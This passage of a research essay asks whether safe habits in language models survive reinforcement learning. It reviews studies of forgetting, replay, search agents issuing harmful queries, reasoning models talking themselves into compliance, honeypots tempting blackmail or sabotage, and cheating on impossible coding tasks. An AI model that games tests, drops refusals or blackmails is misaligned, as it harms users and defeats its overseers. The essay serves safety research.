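*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem earlier, in games and robotics. It divides the situations in a task into "close" ones, which an agent meets as soon as it starts, and "far" ones, which it can reach only by getting through the close ones. An agent that starts with a skill it needs only in the far situations may lose that skill while it is still learning to reach them.

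A simple example is an agent that walks right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It sees the number −c on the way out and +c on the way back, and its log-odds of stepping right are w × (number seen) + b. At the start, it has been trained only for the return trip.

In the first-order formula, the dot product of the outward and return gradients is 1 − c², and the dot product of the outward gradient with itself is 1 + c². With c = 0.5, learning to step right on the way out also pushes the agent right, the wrong direction, on the way back, 60% as strongly. With c = 1 there is no first-order effect, and with c = 2 the outward training improves the return trip. In the experiments, smaller values of c did cause more forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues attribute this to the agent relying more on b, which acts the same way on both legs.

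They found similar losses in three larger tasks.

- In the dungeon game NetHack, the agent had first imitated 115 billion moves by a rule-based program and scored about 5,000 points. It rarely left the first level, so the deeper levels seldom came up early in fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, and it did not recover.
- In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of connected rooms, the agent had learned to play from the seventh room onwards. Its success rate in that room dropped considerably while it practised the earlier ones. After about 20 million steps it got back there and began to improve, but it never regained its old level.
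- A simulated robot arm had to use a hammer, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, in that order. It could already do the last two. It forgot them while learning the first two, and ended up no better than an arm trained from scratch.

These skills would all have helped the agent finish the task, so their loss doesn't show that training penalised them. The robot experiment also shows that a skill can fail when only part of it has changed. After 100,000 steps, the network still gave high probability to some of the right actions for the final stage, but its success rate there had fallen to zero. A safe behaviour that takes several steps, such as noticing a risk, stopping and asking, may likewise fail if only one of them changes.

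Wołczyk and colleagues found that forgetting persisted in networks of different sizes and got worse as the close part of the task grew. However, they didn't study models with more than a billion parameters, and most of their networks learned one task, while a language model starts with many separate skills.

### A penalty on the rollouts or a replay of stored situations

Wołczyk and colleagues tried several ways to preserve old skills. Two of them use the same measure, the KL divergence between the original agent's action probabilities and the current agent's:

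- penalty on the agent's own rollouts: average KL over situations that the *current agent* visits
- replay: average KL over a *stored set* of situations from earlier training

The only difference is where the situations come from, but it changed the results.

| Task | Penalty on own rollouts | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| NetHack, overall score | Best, about 10,000 points | Second best, also above 5,000 |
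| NetHack, box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon | Struggled to keep the skill | Kept practising the skill |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Failed | Best |
| Robot arm | Failed | Best, all four stages solved 80% of the time |

The rollout penalty failed for different reasons in different tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues attribute its failure in *Montezuma's Revenge* and the robot task to its effect on the close situations. The original agent had never learned to handle these situations, so the penalty held the new agent to behaviour that was useless there.

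The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban is more directly relevant to untouched behaviours. The agent's rollouts contained no Sokoban levels at the start of fine-tuning, so the penalty had nothing from Sokoban to compare, but replay included these levels from the start. Sokoban also gives no immediate reward, so an agent that reached it had a short-term reason to do something else.

The KL penalty in language model training is usually computed on rollouts too, though it often measures the divergence in the opposite direction. If no rollout contains a malware request, the model could go from refusing every such request to fulfilling every one without increasing the measured penalty.

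The penalty can still help indirectly by limiting the changes that spill over. If it let asking fall only to 50% in the coding example, instead of 20%, refusals would end at about 90% instead of 83%. But this protection depends on how much the penalty restrains behaviour in the situations the agent visits, and a developer who wants the agent to learn a new task will often keep the penalty weak.

Replaying a malware request during training adds a term for refusal to the update. But the developer has to know which situations to store, and the stored behaviour has to be worth keeping. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that it may be hard to tell where to preserve an agent's original behaviour, and that these methods can stop the agent from improving if that behaviour was poor.

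### What later work found in language models

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same objection to GRPO's usual penalty, which is computed on the current task and so can prevent forgetting only when the new data are close enough to the old. The paper proves that the KL divergence on the *old* task, measured over the situations the old model would visit, limits how much reward the model can lose on that task. The divergence on the *new* task, which Shenfeld and colleagues found to predict forgetting, does not guarantee such a limit.

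Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, reach a similar view from experiments. They found that public reasoning models had become worse at perception and at staying faithful to their sources. They then trained two Qwen vision-language models, with three and seven billion parameters, while replaying general data and adjusting the weight of each objective. The models kept their general abilities and improved at reasoning.

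Sampling makes the problem worse for behaviours that come up rarely. If a trigger appears in one rollout in 10,000 and a batch holds 512 rollouts, 95% of batches contain no example of it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that an update from such a batch acts as if only the new task existed. Its remedy is to mix stored samples into every batch and reweight them, so that the old behaviour always appears but the average objective stays the same.

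A model can generate the stored examples itself. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model with two million parameters learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition one after another. Replaying text that the model had generated without a prompt fully preserved its earlier skills. This method works less well for rare safe behaviours, because a model writing without a prompt will seldom produce a malware request and its own refusal, so a developer would have to supply the requests.

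Replay can also protect behaviours beyond the examples it contains, which is a helpful kind of spill-over. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) stores correct solutions from the starting model and replays them only when training has made them much less likely. GRPO alone caused severe forgetting of the starting model's correct solutions. With adaptive replay, forgetting fell to between 0% and 4%, including for solutions to problems outside the training set.

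These experiments measured skills, and it would be a further step to show that replay protects refusals through a long on-policy run.

### Search agents that refuse but still search

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025, later revised), Yang, Padarha and colleagues tested a safety behaviour in agents. They used PPO or GRPO to train instruction-tuned models (Qwen 2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion) to answer questions by searching Wikipedia or the web.

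The questions came from two standard datasets, Natural Questions (307,000 questions) and HotpotQA (91,000 questions that require combining several facts). A correct answer in the right format earned a reward of 1. A wrong answer could still earn 0.3 if the format was valid and the search had found the right answer. These questions are unlikely to include many harmful requests, so refusal was probably close to untouched.

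Yang and colleagues then gave the models harmful instructions from four public benchmarks. A judge model scored how firmly each response refused, how safe the answer was, and how safe each search query was. On a sample of 100 instructions, its scores correlated well with those of human raters (0.82 to 0.88).

With Wikipedia search, plain refusal stayed about level after training. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen scored 92.5%, against 91.8% for the instruction-tuned model, and Llama scored 97.1%, against 96.2%. With web search, Qwen scored 91.1% after training, somewhat lower than the instruction-tuned model's 95.8%.

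In a further test, Yang and colleagues made the models search before they could refuse. The safety score of the trained Qwen's queries fell from 72.3 to as low as 22.7 (69%), and Llama's fell from 37.5 to 11.4 (70%). The trained models often searched for further details of the harmful request, while the originals more often searched for something safe, such as the legal consequences, and then stopped.

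We shouldn't attribute the whole 69% drop to reinforcement learning. The paper's abstract presents it as a comparison with the instruction-tuned models, but according to the detailed scores, it compares the trained model with itself, with and without the forced search. The forced search also affected models that had no search training. The instruction-tuned Qwen scored only 37.0 in the experiment that tested a remedy. The trained model's worst result is about 14 points below that, but about 50 points below its own score without the forced search. The 14-point gap is a rough estimate because the two scores come from different experiments.

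The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Yang and colleagues report that the trained models' queries were less safe than the original models' queries across both model families, several sizes and both algorithms. However, they ran each configuration only once.

### Why the queries changed when the refusals didn't

Yang and colleagues argue that the reward favours queries that mirror the question, because such queries tend to find the answer. Instruction tuning had taught the models to refuse a harmful request and perhaps turn it into a harmless search. When the forced search skips the refusal, the models mirror the harmful request, as the reward has trained them to do. As training went on, the models answered more questions correctly and their queries under the forced search became less safe.

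As in Cho and colleagues' maths training, the rollouts probably contained few refusals to penalise. But nearly every successful rollout contains a query that closely follows the user's words. Copying a request into a search box is much the same action whether it is about a film star or a bomb, so the gradients for writing queries are probably very similar in the two cases.

A refusal score also may not show the change, because the model can refuse in its answer and still look up harmful material. Even without the forced search, the trained Llama issued harmful queries in 57.1% of cases with web search, though its refusal score was 97.2%.

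Yang and colleagues also found that training changed the models' internal activity. They compared this activity before harmful and harmless searches and took the average difference as a "direction". Moving the activity along this direction changed how safe the queries were. By step 200 of training, the models' activity was about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end as that of the original models.

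They then used this direction as a penalty during training:

reward = task reward − λ × max(0, alignment of the search with the harmful direction)

The alignment was measured with a frozen copy of the original model, and λ was set to 16. The training questions were all harmless, but about 10% of Qwen's queries still fell on the harmful side, so the penalty applied to them. After 200 steps, Qwen's search safety under the forced search was 39.7, slightly above the original's 37.0, with little loss of question-answering accuracy. Llama's search safety was 24.8, compared with 22.5 for the original.

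A penalty along a random direction did not help. Training only on harmful requests, with the penalty and no task reward, also failed because the model stopped searching or wrote meaningless queries.

The remedy relied on spill-over, since a penalty on ordinary questions changed behaviour on harmful ones. But it only returned the models to their starting point, where a score of about 40 out of 100 still means many harmful queries. Yang and colleagues tested it with the same forced search that exposed the problem, so another way round the refusal might still work.

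The main training runs included a KL penalty, but it didn't prevent the decline. We would expect this if few rollouts contained harmful requests, but the penalty was also very light, with a coefficient of 0.001. GRPO reduced search safety more than PPO did. Yang and colleagues think this may be because GRPO gives every token in a successful rollout the same credit, including those in the query.

### Refusals after training on maths and code

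In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2026), Yong and Bach report much larger losses of refusal than Cho and colleagues did. Yong and Bach tested nine public reasoning models on 313 harmful requests. These models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were trained from.

The models had learned to reason in different ways:

- The s1.1 models and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 learned by supervised training on worked examples.
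- UniReason and Nvidia's Nemotron learned by reinforcement learning alone.
- Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning had both.

The supervised results fit Cho and colleagues' finding that this kind of training weakens refusals. The reinforcement learning results fit much less well, because Cho and colleagues' instruction-tuned models changed by only about one percentage point.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they tested the models. Cho and colleagues found that s1.1-32B gave harmful responses 34.9% of the time on average, while Yong and Bach found rates of 60% or more for every reasoning model they tested, including s1.1-32B. Yong and Bach had each model reason for 500 tokens before it answered, which gives it more opportunities to find grounds for complying. The reinforcement-trained models in the two studies also had different starting points and training data. The studies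 therefore show only that reinforcement learning on harmless tasks preserved refusals in some models under one kind of test.

When Yong and Bach asked three of the models to classify the requests, they correctly labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe, so they hadn't forgotten which requests were harmful. In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the reasoning contained a step that excused the request, for example by assuming that the user was a security professional. These excuses don't appear to come from the training examples, since Yong and Bach did not find their most common phrases in s1.1's data.

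They traced the change in s1.1-7B to a general increase in compliance. The model's internal activity in response to harmful requests had moved strongly towards a direction associated with doing what the user asks. This resembles the shared weight in the coding example, since practice at solving whatever problem it is given could strengthen a tendency that also applies to harmful requests. They measured this shift only in a supervised model, so we don't know whether the models trained with reinforcement learning changed in the same way.

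Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the supervised training raised the refusal rate on safety benchmarks above 95% without harming the model's reasoning. Much like replay, these examples brought the missing trigger into training, although they were new rather than stored.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Spill-over can also reach situations that look very different from those in training. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximise a model's payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets the highest payoff. The opponent tended to cooperate throughout training, so the model learned to defect.

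Jiao and colleagues then gave the trained model different tasks, including the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another who has no say. The trained model was consistently more selfish than the original. This experiment shows that rewarding a model in one kind of choice can change how it makes another kind that never came up in training, although games and questionnaires are weak evidence about how an agent would behave in real work.

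The effect can also be beneficial. In a small supervised experiment, a four-billion-parameter model had learned to give conservative answers only to conservative users, and it nearly always gave them such answers. After further training on liberal users alone, to whom it already gave the desired answers, it gave conservative answers to conservative users about 12% of the time.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested beneficial spill-over on a larger scale. They wrote scenarios that called for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks, in twelve domains including health, law and engineering. They replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with these scenarios and rewarded responses that showed the trait. They compared the resulting model with one trained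 on the ordinary mix alone, using the same amount of computation.

The model with the added scenarios did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was statistically significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three. For instance, it was less deceptive in its use of tools, although the added scenarios didn't train for good behaviour in tool use.

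In a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations for the 5%. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly, and got significantly worse on one. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This suggests that our coding agent could learn to report failing tests more honestly even if its training contains no failing tests, though a model that scores 0.400 still cheats often.

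Another comparison shows that the reward mattered, not just the subject of the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same multi-domain scenarios but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. In terms of the first-order formula, both runs had about the same situations and visit rates, but the reward differences changed.

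One explanation for such broad effects is that many safe behaviours depend on a few general tendencies, so training that strengthens or weakens a tendency changes all the behaviours that depend on it. Jagadeesh and colleagues found some support for this across OpenAI's models. A single factor accounted for 28% of the variation in scores on alignment evaluations, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance. But the average correlation between two evaluations was only about 0.11, so a developer who sees honesty improve after a training run has little basis for assuming that refusals, or care with other people's credentials, improved too.

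## Does it matter how the behaviour was seeded?

Suppose two coding agents each refuse 95% of malware requests after the warm start. One learned from examples that all end in the same stock apology, and the other from answers that explain what the code would do and whom it would hurt. Measuring their refusal rates wouldn't reveal this difference, but the rates might diverge after the same later training.

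The seeding method could affect how long a habit lasts by changing how probable the safe action becomes, how many kinds of situation the examples cover, or whether the model learns a general principle behind many habits. Most published experiments change more than one of these at once.

### Showing the action or explaining it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, compares several ways of seeding safe behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three *honeypots*, invented situations that tempt an agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

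The first training set contained about 10,000 transcripts from scenarios similar to the test, selected because the model resisted the temptation. Supervised training on this set lowered the rate only to 15%. Responses for the second set were sampled with extra instructions in the prompt, for example to be open and to leave final decisions to humans, and the instructions were removed before training. The model resisted the temptation in these transcripts too, but it more often discussed the values at stake. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

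Three million tokens of quite different data worked as well as those 85 million. This data consists of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model never has to act on its own. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated test of misaligned behaviour.

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the starting rate. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples work better when they include good reasons for the action.

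All these rates describe models after supervised training, so they show how well the seeding worked but not how long it lasts.

### Four starting points, one kind of reinforcement learning

To test persistence, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. They first trained three of them on synthetic documents about the constitution, written to resemble ordinary web text.

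| Version | Constitution documents? | Supervised examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Generic chat and agent work, mostly maths, coding and other harmless tasks |
| 2 | Yes | The same generic examples |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality examples of avoiding harm |
| 4 | Yes | Answers about the model's own values and beliefs |

They then ran reinforcement learning on a subset of Anthropic's environments that target harmlessness, and tested the models throughout the run. According to a shorter account of the same work, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the versions that were more aligned at the start stayed more aligned than the others. They misbehaved less and did more that the evaluators considered admirable.

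This is good evidence that the benefits of seeding can last through reinforcement learning. But the environments rewarded the kind of behaviour that the seeding had taught, so the result doesn't show what would happen if safe behaviour reduced reward. Kutasov and colleagues say they neither claim nor believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit the reward in environments that encourage it.

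We also can't tell from the experiment whether equally safe models differ in what survives training, because the four versions weren't equally safe to begin with. In the two-action model, if a habit starts out more common in one model than in another, it stays more common there as long as both face the same visit rate and reward difference, whether the reward favours the habit or penalises it. We would therefore expect a lasting lead from a higher starting probability alone, even if teaching principles did nothing extra to make the behaviour last.

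### Later training that doesn't reward safety

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment in which the later training had no safety component. *Midtraining* is further training on documents, done after a model's general pretraining and before its fine-tuning. OpenAI trained one copy of a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action, and a second copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the misaligned one. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had supervised training and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions.

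On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ended in the expected order, with the aligned one best. On most of the chat tests, the aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same. On agent tests, including impossible coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The seeding may have faded during reinforcement learning, or it may never have affected agent work.

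The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had reported a more lasting effect. Its models stayed more aligned than a baseline after identical fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO. Neither stage is on-policy reinforcement learning, and both included safety examples. Behaviours may also last longer if they are learned earlier. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviours learned in fine-tuning, while those learned in pretraining are far more robust.

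The contrast between Anthropic's and OpenAI's results fits the idea that seeded behaviour lasts when later training rewards it, but the evidence is weak because the two companies also used different documents and models.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had more control over what the later training favoured. In their invented setting, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk can pick the cheapest crew or follow the Charter, a set of rules about qualifications and fair turns that never mentions cost. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the Charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the Charter required.

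When the two rules disagreed, this model followed the Charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then changed 164 of the examples (2%) so that the clerk chose the cheapest crew in violation of the Charter, and repeated the fine-tuning. The resulting model followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and less often when doing so cost more. In conversation, however, the two versions showed about equal knowledge and endorsement of the Charter, so a developer who only talked to them would have thought the seeding was equally intact in both.

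Those 164 examples were supervised. Baines and colleagues also tried GRPO on another model, Gemma-4-26B, using only cases in which the two rules agree, so following the Charter when they disagree was an untouched behaviour. After supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of cases, the documents had raised Charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control. After GRPO without a reasoning step, the difference was 8 points, and both the document-trained model and the control mostly preferred the cheapest crew.

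When the model could reason first, 256 steps of GRPO reduced the benefit of the documents only slightly. The model often drew on ideas from the Charter in its reasoning, and sometimes quoted it, but then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Picking the cheapest crew is a much simpler rule than applying the Charter, and it earned just as much reward in training, which may be why the models drifted towards it.

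Most of these results come from a single seed in a simple fictional setting, and Baines and colleagues expect that frontier developers have better methods. Even so, the GRPO result is a warning about untouched behaviours, because it shows that a model can learn a new reason for an action it already takes. The change will show only where the old and new reasons lead to different actions.

### Stock refusals as outliers

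Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that many refusals are fragile because of how developers word them. They call a refusal an *outlier* if it has two properties:

- The original model would have been unlikely to write it. They measure this with *perplexity*, which is higher the more a text surprises a model.
- It hardly varies with the request. They measure this with self-BLEU, a score of how much a set of responses resemble one another.

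Two instruction-tuned models were each given 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions. The most common five-word opening in each set appeared in about 1% of responses to harmless instructions and more than 20% of responses to harmful ones. Half of the Llama model's responses to harmful instructions began with the same four words.

Zhang and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, unrelated sentence. The models learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps. The two targets also produced similarly sized gradients in the model's output layer (58.6 and 54.4), while safe answers written for each request produced much smaller gradients (7.3). These results suggest that learning a stock refusal is much like memorising an arbitrary string.

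Their remedy, NEST, changes the answers the model learns from. For supervised training, they asked an instruction-tuned model to analyse why each request was harmful and then respond. That model tended to give stock refusals, so they first weakened its refusals by briefly training it on 100 harmful examples and adjusting its internal activity. The share of training answers that opened with a conventional refusal fell from 93.9% to 0.2%, and the average answer grew from 36 to 117 words.

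The table shows how often three models gave harmful answers to a standard set of harmful requests, before and after a second round of training. The first round used 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, and the second used another 10,000 harmless instructions.

| Model | Stock refusals | An instruction-tuned model's usual answers | NEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 75% | 47% → 64% | 29% → 59% |
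| Mistral-7B | 24% → 87% | 18% → 73% | 11% → 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% → 80% | 38% → 69% | 35% → 61% |

NEST was safest in every row both before and after the second round. Its advantage over the usual answers shrank during that round for Qwen (from 18 points to 5) and Mistral (from 8 to 3), and grew only for Llama (from 3 to 8). Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from starting safer, and only the Llama result clearly shows better retention.

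One of their experiments comes close to comparing two equally safe models. They used DPO to train one Mistral model on pairs chosen from 50 of its own responses to each prompt, favouring safe and helpful ones, and another on standard pairs. The two models answered 0.2% and 0.1% of harmful requests harmfully. After further training on harmless instructions, the rates were 71.3% and 75.4%. This gap is somewhat larger than the variation across three random seeds, so how the behaviour was seeded probably did matter. But the gap is very small compared with the rise of more than 70 percentage points in both models.

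Even here, the two models may not have started with the same refusal rate. The test had 520 prompts, so a rate of 0.2% is one harmful answer. With so few prompts, the test can't distinguish a model that refuses 99.9% of the time from one that refuses 99.99% of the time, and in the two-action model the one that refuses more often would take far longer to change.

None of these tests used on-policy reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues seeded safety with supervised training or DPO, then continued with supervised training on general instructions or, in one check, maths problems. Shenfeld and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, found that supervised training usually erodes old behaviour much more than GRPO does, so we can't assume that a reinforcement learning run would cause the same losses.

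The perplexity measure is also only a rough guide to retention. Within each of the three supervised settings, lower perplexity went with better retention (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67), but across all three the correlation was 0.28. Zhang and colleagues recommend the measure for screening possible training answers, but don't claim that low perplexity makes a behaviour last.

### Firm habits leave less variety to learn from

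A developer could train a safe habit harder, making it more probable. A more probable habit takes longer to reverse, and the same spill-over lowers its rate by fewer percentage points. In the earlier coding example, spill-over cut malware refusals from 95% to 83%. The same shift in log-odds would cut a refusal rate of 99% only to 96%.

Firm seeding protects needless refusals as well as necessary ones, because on-policy training can improve only on what the model tries. Suppose an agent refuses 99.9% of requests that mention a security flaw, including harmless ones about fixing it. With eight rollouts per prompt, only about one group in 125 contains an attempt to help, so even a generous reward for helping is rarely given. At a refusal rate of 95%, about one group in three contains an attempt.

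Kim and colleagues found a drawback of this kind in the training run described earlier, which used GRPO to reward safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on the rest. Their warm start used about 3,600 reasoning examples that DeepSeek-R1 generated in response to harmful requests, and they compared two ways of training on them.

| Warm start | Learning rate | Passes through the data | Result after GRPO |
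|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.00003 | 3 | Better balance of safety and helpfulness, over a wider range |
| Heavy | 0.0001 | 6 | Worse balance, over a narrower range |

The heavy version reasoned more confidently about safety before GRPO, but its responses were less varied. Kim and colleagues attribute the light version's advantage to its more varied responses, which let the model explore more helpful answers to harmless prompts. They didn't require the examples to be perfectly safe, because the reward would later correct the unsafe ones.

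That reasoning depends on the reward. If reinforcement learning will reward the habit, a light warm start risks little, since training can strengthen whatever the model does imperfectly. If training will penalise the habit, a light start leaves more unsafe attempts for training to reinforce, and the habit disappears sooner. If the trigger never comes up in training, firm seeding doesn't reduce exploration there, though heavy supervised training may still reduce variety in the tasks that do come up. Kim and colleagues tested only the case where the habit is rewarded, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

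A developer may be able to avoid part of this trade-off, because a model can refuse consistently while varying how it words the refusal. Zhang and colleagues' request-specific answers encourage this variety, although their experiments had no later stage in which it could help exploration.

### Starting probability, coverage or a shared principle?

A behaviour's starting probability matters because of the update rule, but a high starting probability protects the behaviour only temporarily. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small simulated networks that had learned rules of conduct broke them less than 0.7% of the time. Training then rewarded only task completion, and the networks came to break the rules 99.9% of the time. At each of four learning rates, the violation rate passed 99% within five encounters with each situation. Networks that kept replaying their earlier training broke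 the rules at most 0.01% of the time throughout. These networks are far simpler than language models, so the speed of the change may not carry over.

Most of the evidence on coverage is about whether a behaviour carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues trace much of Claude 4's misbehaviour as an agent to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour depended partly on an irrelevant detail. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the chat environments, the model improved faster on the honeypots, even though it never needed the tools.

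Baines and colleagues taught models an invented programming language from documents, then fine-tuned them on examples that used four of its rules. The models got better at those four rules and worse at four others that the documents had taught but the examples left out. In the crew-assignment task, models learned every Charter clause that the fine-tuning examples demonstrated, with or without the documents. For two clauses that the examples left out, the documents raised adherence from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. These results are some evidence that developers who want a behaviour to be reliable should demonstrate it rather than count on the model to infer it from a description.

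The best evidence for a general principle is the advice data, since conversations about users' dilemmas changed how the model behaved in its own dilemmas. This shows that a principle can spread behaviour widely, but not that the behaviour then lasts longer. Jagadeesh and colleagues come closer to testing that. After rewarding their model for beneficial traits, they fine-tuned it on harmful examples, and its score on a misalignment test dropped by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model from before reinforcement learning. They note that the comparison can't separate the effect of the traits from that of the large amount of reinforcement learning.

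A shared principle could also make several habits fail together, as the shared weight for general caution did in the earlier coding example. If our agent asks before deleting files and avoids other people's credentials for the same reason, training that penalises asking may weaken both habits. If it had learned them separately, losing one would be less likely to affect the other.

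## How can survival be forecast before a run and checked during it?

Besides measuring how reliably a seeded habit appears, a developer needs to know its visit rate and reward difference to forecast what a run will do to it. She can estimate both before the run because she already has the warm-started model, training tasks and grader.

### Three estimates from the warm-started model

For each habit, the researcher first writes down the trigger, the safe action and the alternative. These must be narrow enough that two people reading the same transcript would agree on what happened. For example, the trigger might be "the next command would delete a file the agent didn't create", where the safe action is to ask the user and the alternative is to run the command. A description like "is careful with files" is too vague.

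She then lets the warm-started model attempt a sample of the training tasks, with the same tools, step limit and grader as the planned run. She estimates the visit rate as the share of rollouts that reach the trigger, and the starting probability as the share of those rollouts in which the model behaves safely. If no rollout reaches the trigger, she can estimate the starting probability from test prompts she writes herself.

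The reward difference is harder to estimate because the agent may ask more often on hard tasks, which it also fails more often. If she compares the average reward of rollouts in which the agent asked with that of rollouts in which it didn't, she may mistake the effect of difficulty for an effect of asking. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, whether or not it asks, and it asks on 20% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. It then succeeds in 42% of the rollouts in which it asks and 78% of those in which it doesn't. The raw difference is −0.36, although asking had no effect on success.

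A better method is to continue the same trajectory in two ways. The developer pauses a rollout at the trigger and saves the agent's context and the state of its environment. In one set of copies the agent asks, and in the other it deletes the files. The model continues each copy to the end, and the usual grader scores it. The difference between the two average rewards, taken over many triggers, estimates D. Both sets share the same task and the same actions before the trigger, so differences in these can't bias the comparison. The update also depends on this difference, because an advantage compares actions in the same situation.

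The copies should branch before the model has decided what to do in its reasoning. Otherwise, some copies will show the model planning to ask and then deleting, which it would seldom write, and the rest of the rollout may be just as unnatural. If the model almost never takes the alternative action on its own, the developer has to write that action in or take it from another model's rollout.

Small differences take many continuations to detect. With pass/fail rewards, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.71/√n, where n is the number of continuations of each kind. Detecting a D of −0.1 at two standard errors therefore takes up to 200 of each, and detecting −0.02 takes up to 5,000. The larger sample may be worth the computation if the trainer uses standard GRPO, which can magnify a small loss of reward.

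### A forecast for the coding agent

The numbers in this example are invented. The developer samples 20,000 rollouts, eight on each of 2,500 tasks. The planned run has 2,000 updates of 1,000 rollouts each, or two million rollouts in all. As before, a skill that comes up in every rollout takes 50 updates to rise from 5% to 50%, so we can convert the two-action model's units of time into updates.

| Habit | Visit rate | Safe at the start | Reward difference | Updates to fall to 50% | Forecast for the end of the run | Confidence |
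|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to write malware | 0 in 20,000 | 95% | No visits to measure | No direct effect | At least 90% | 75% |
| Asks before deleting files | 8% | 90% | −0.3 | 1,100 | Below 50% | 80% |
| Reports failing tests | 15% | 85% | −0.4 | 300 | Below 50% | 90% |
| Uses only its own credentials | 0.2% | 97.5% | −0.5 | 93,000 | At least 90% | 60% |

Each forecast is about the agent's behaviour on a fixed set of triggers that training never uses, so anyone can check it afterwards.

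By the formula, honest reporting would end at about 2% and asking before deletion at about 13%. The forecasts are only that both will be below 50%, because clipping and a KL penalty may slow the decline. The forecast for asking before deletion is less certain because the agent may learn to work without deleting anything, which would make the habit of asking last longer. The habit would instead fall to 50% sooner, in about 400 updates rather than 1,100, if the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation and nothing else varies within the groups.

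The malware forecast has to rely on experiments because the formula leaves out spill-over. Cho and colleagues found losses of about one percentage point in models that could already refuse, but Yong and Bach found much larger losses. That disagreement is the reason for stopping at 75%.

The formula predicts almost no change for credentials, but this forecast is the least certain because the visit rate and the reward difference may both grow during the run. Uncertainty about the starting probability matters less. The agent came across a stray key in 40 rollouts and left it alone in 39. Even if the true starting probability were 87%, about the lowest value consistent with those counts, the habit would take about 21,000 updates to fall to 50%.

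### What zero sightings leave open

If a trigger has visit rate v, the chance of missing it in n independent rollouts is (1−v)ⁿ. If no rollout visits the trigger, setting this chance to 5% and solving for v gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. The table applies this bound to a run of two million rollouts. The last column assumes a habit that starts at 95% and would lose 0.7 of the reward at each trigger.

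| Independent rollouts with no trigger | Upper bound on visit rate | Visits still possible in the run | Updates to fall to 50% at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60,000 | 2,400 |
| 2,500 | 0.12% | 2,400 | 60,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 300 | 480,000 |

The middle row applies to the invented example. If a task contains a request for malware, all eight rollouts on that task contain it, so the developer has at most 2,500 independent observations. If her method of spotting triggers misses half of them, the bound doubles.

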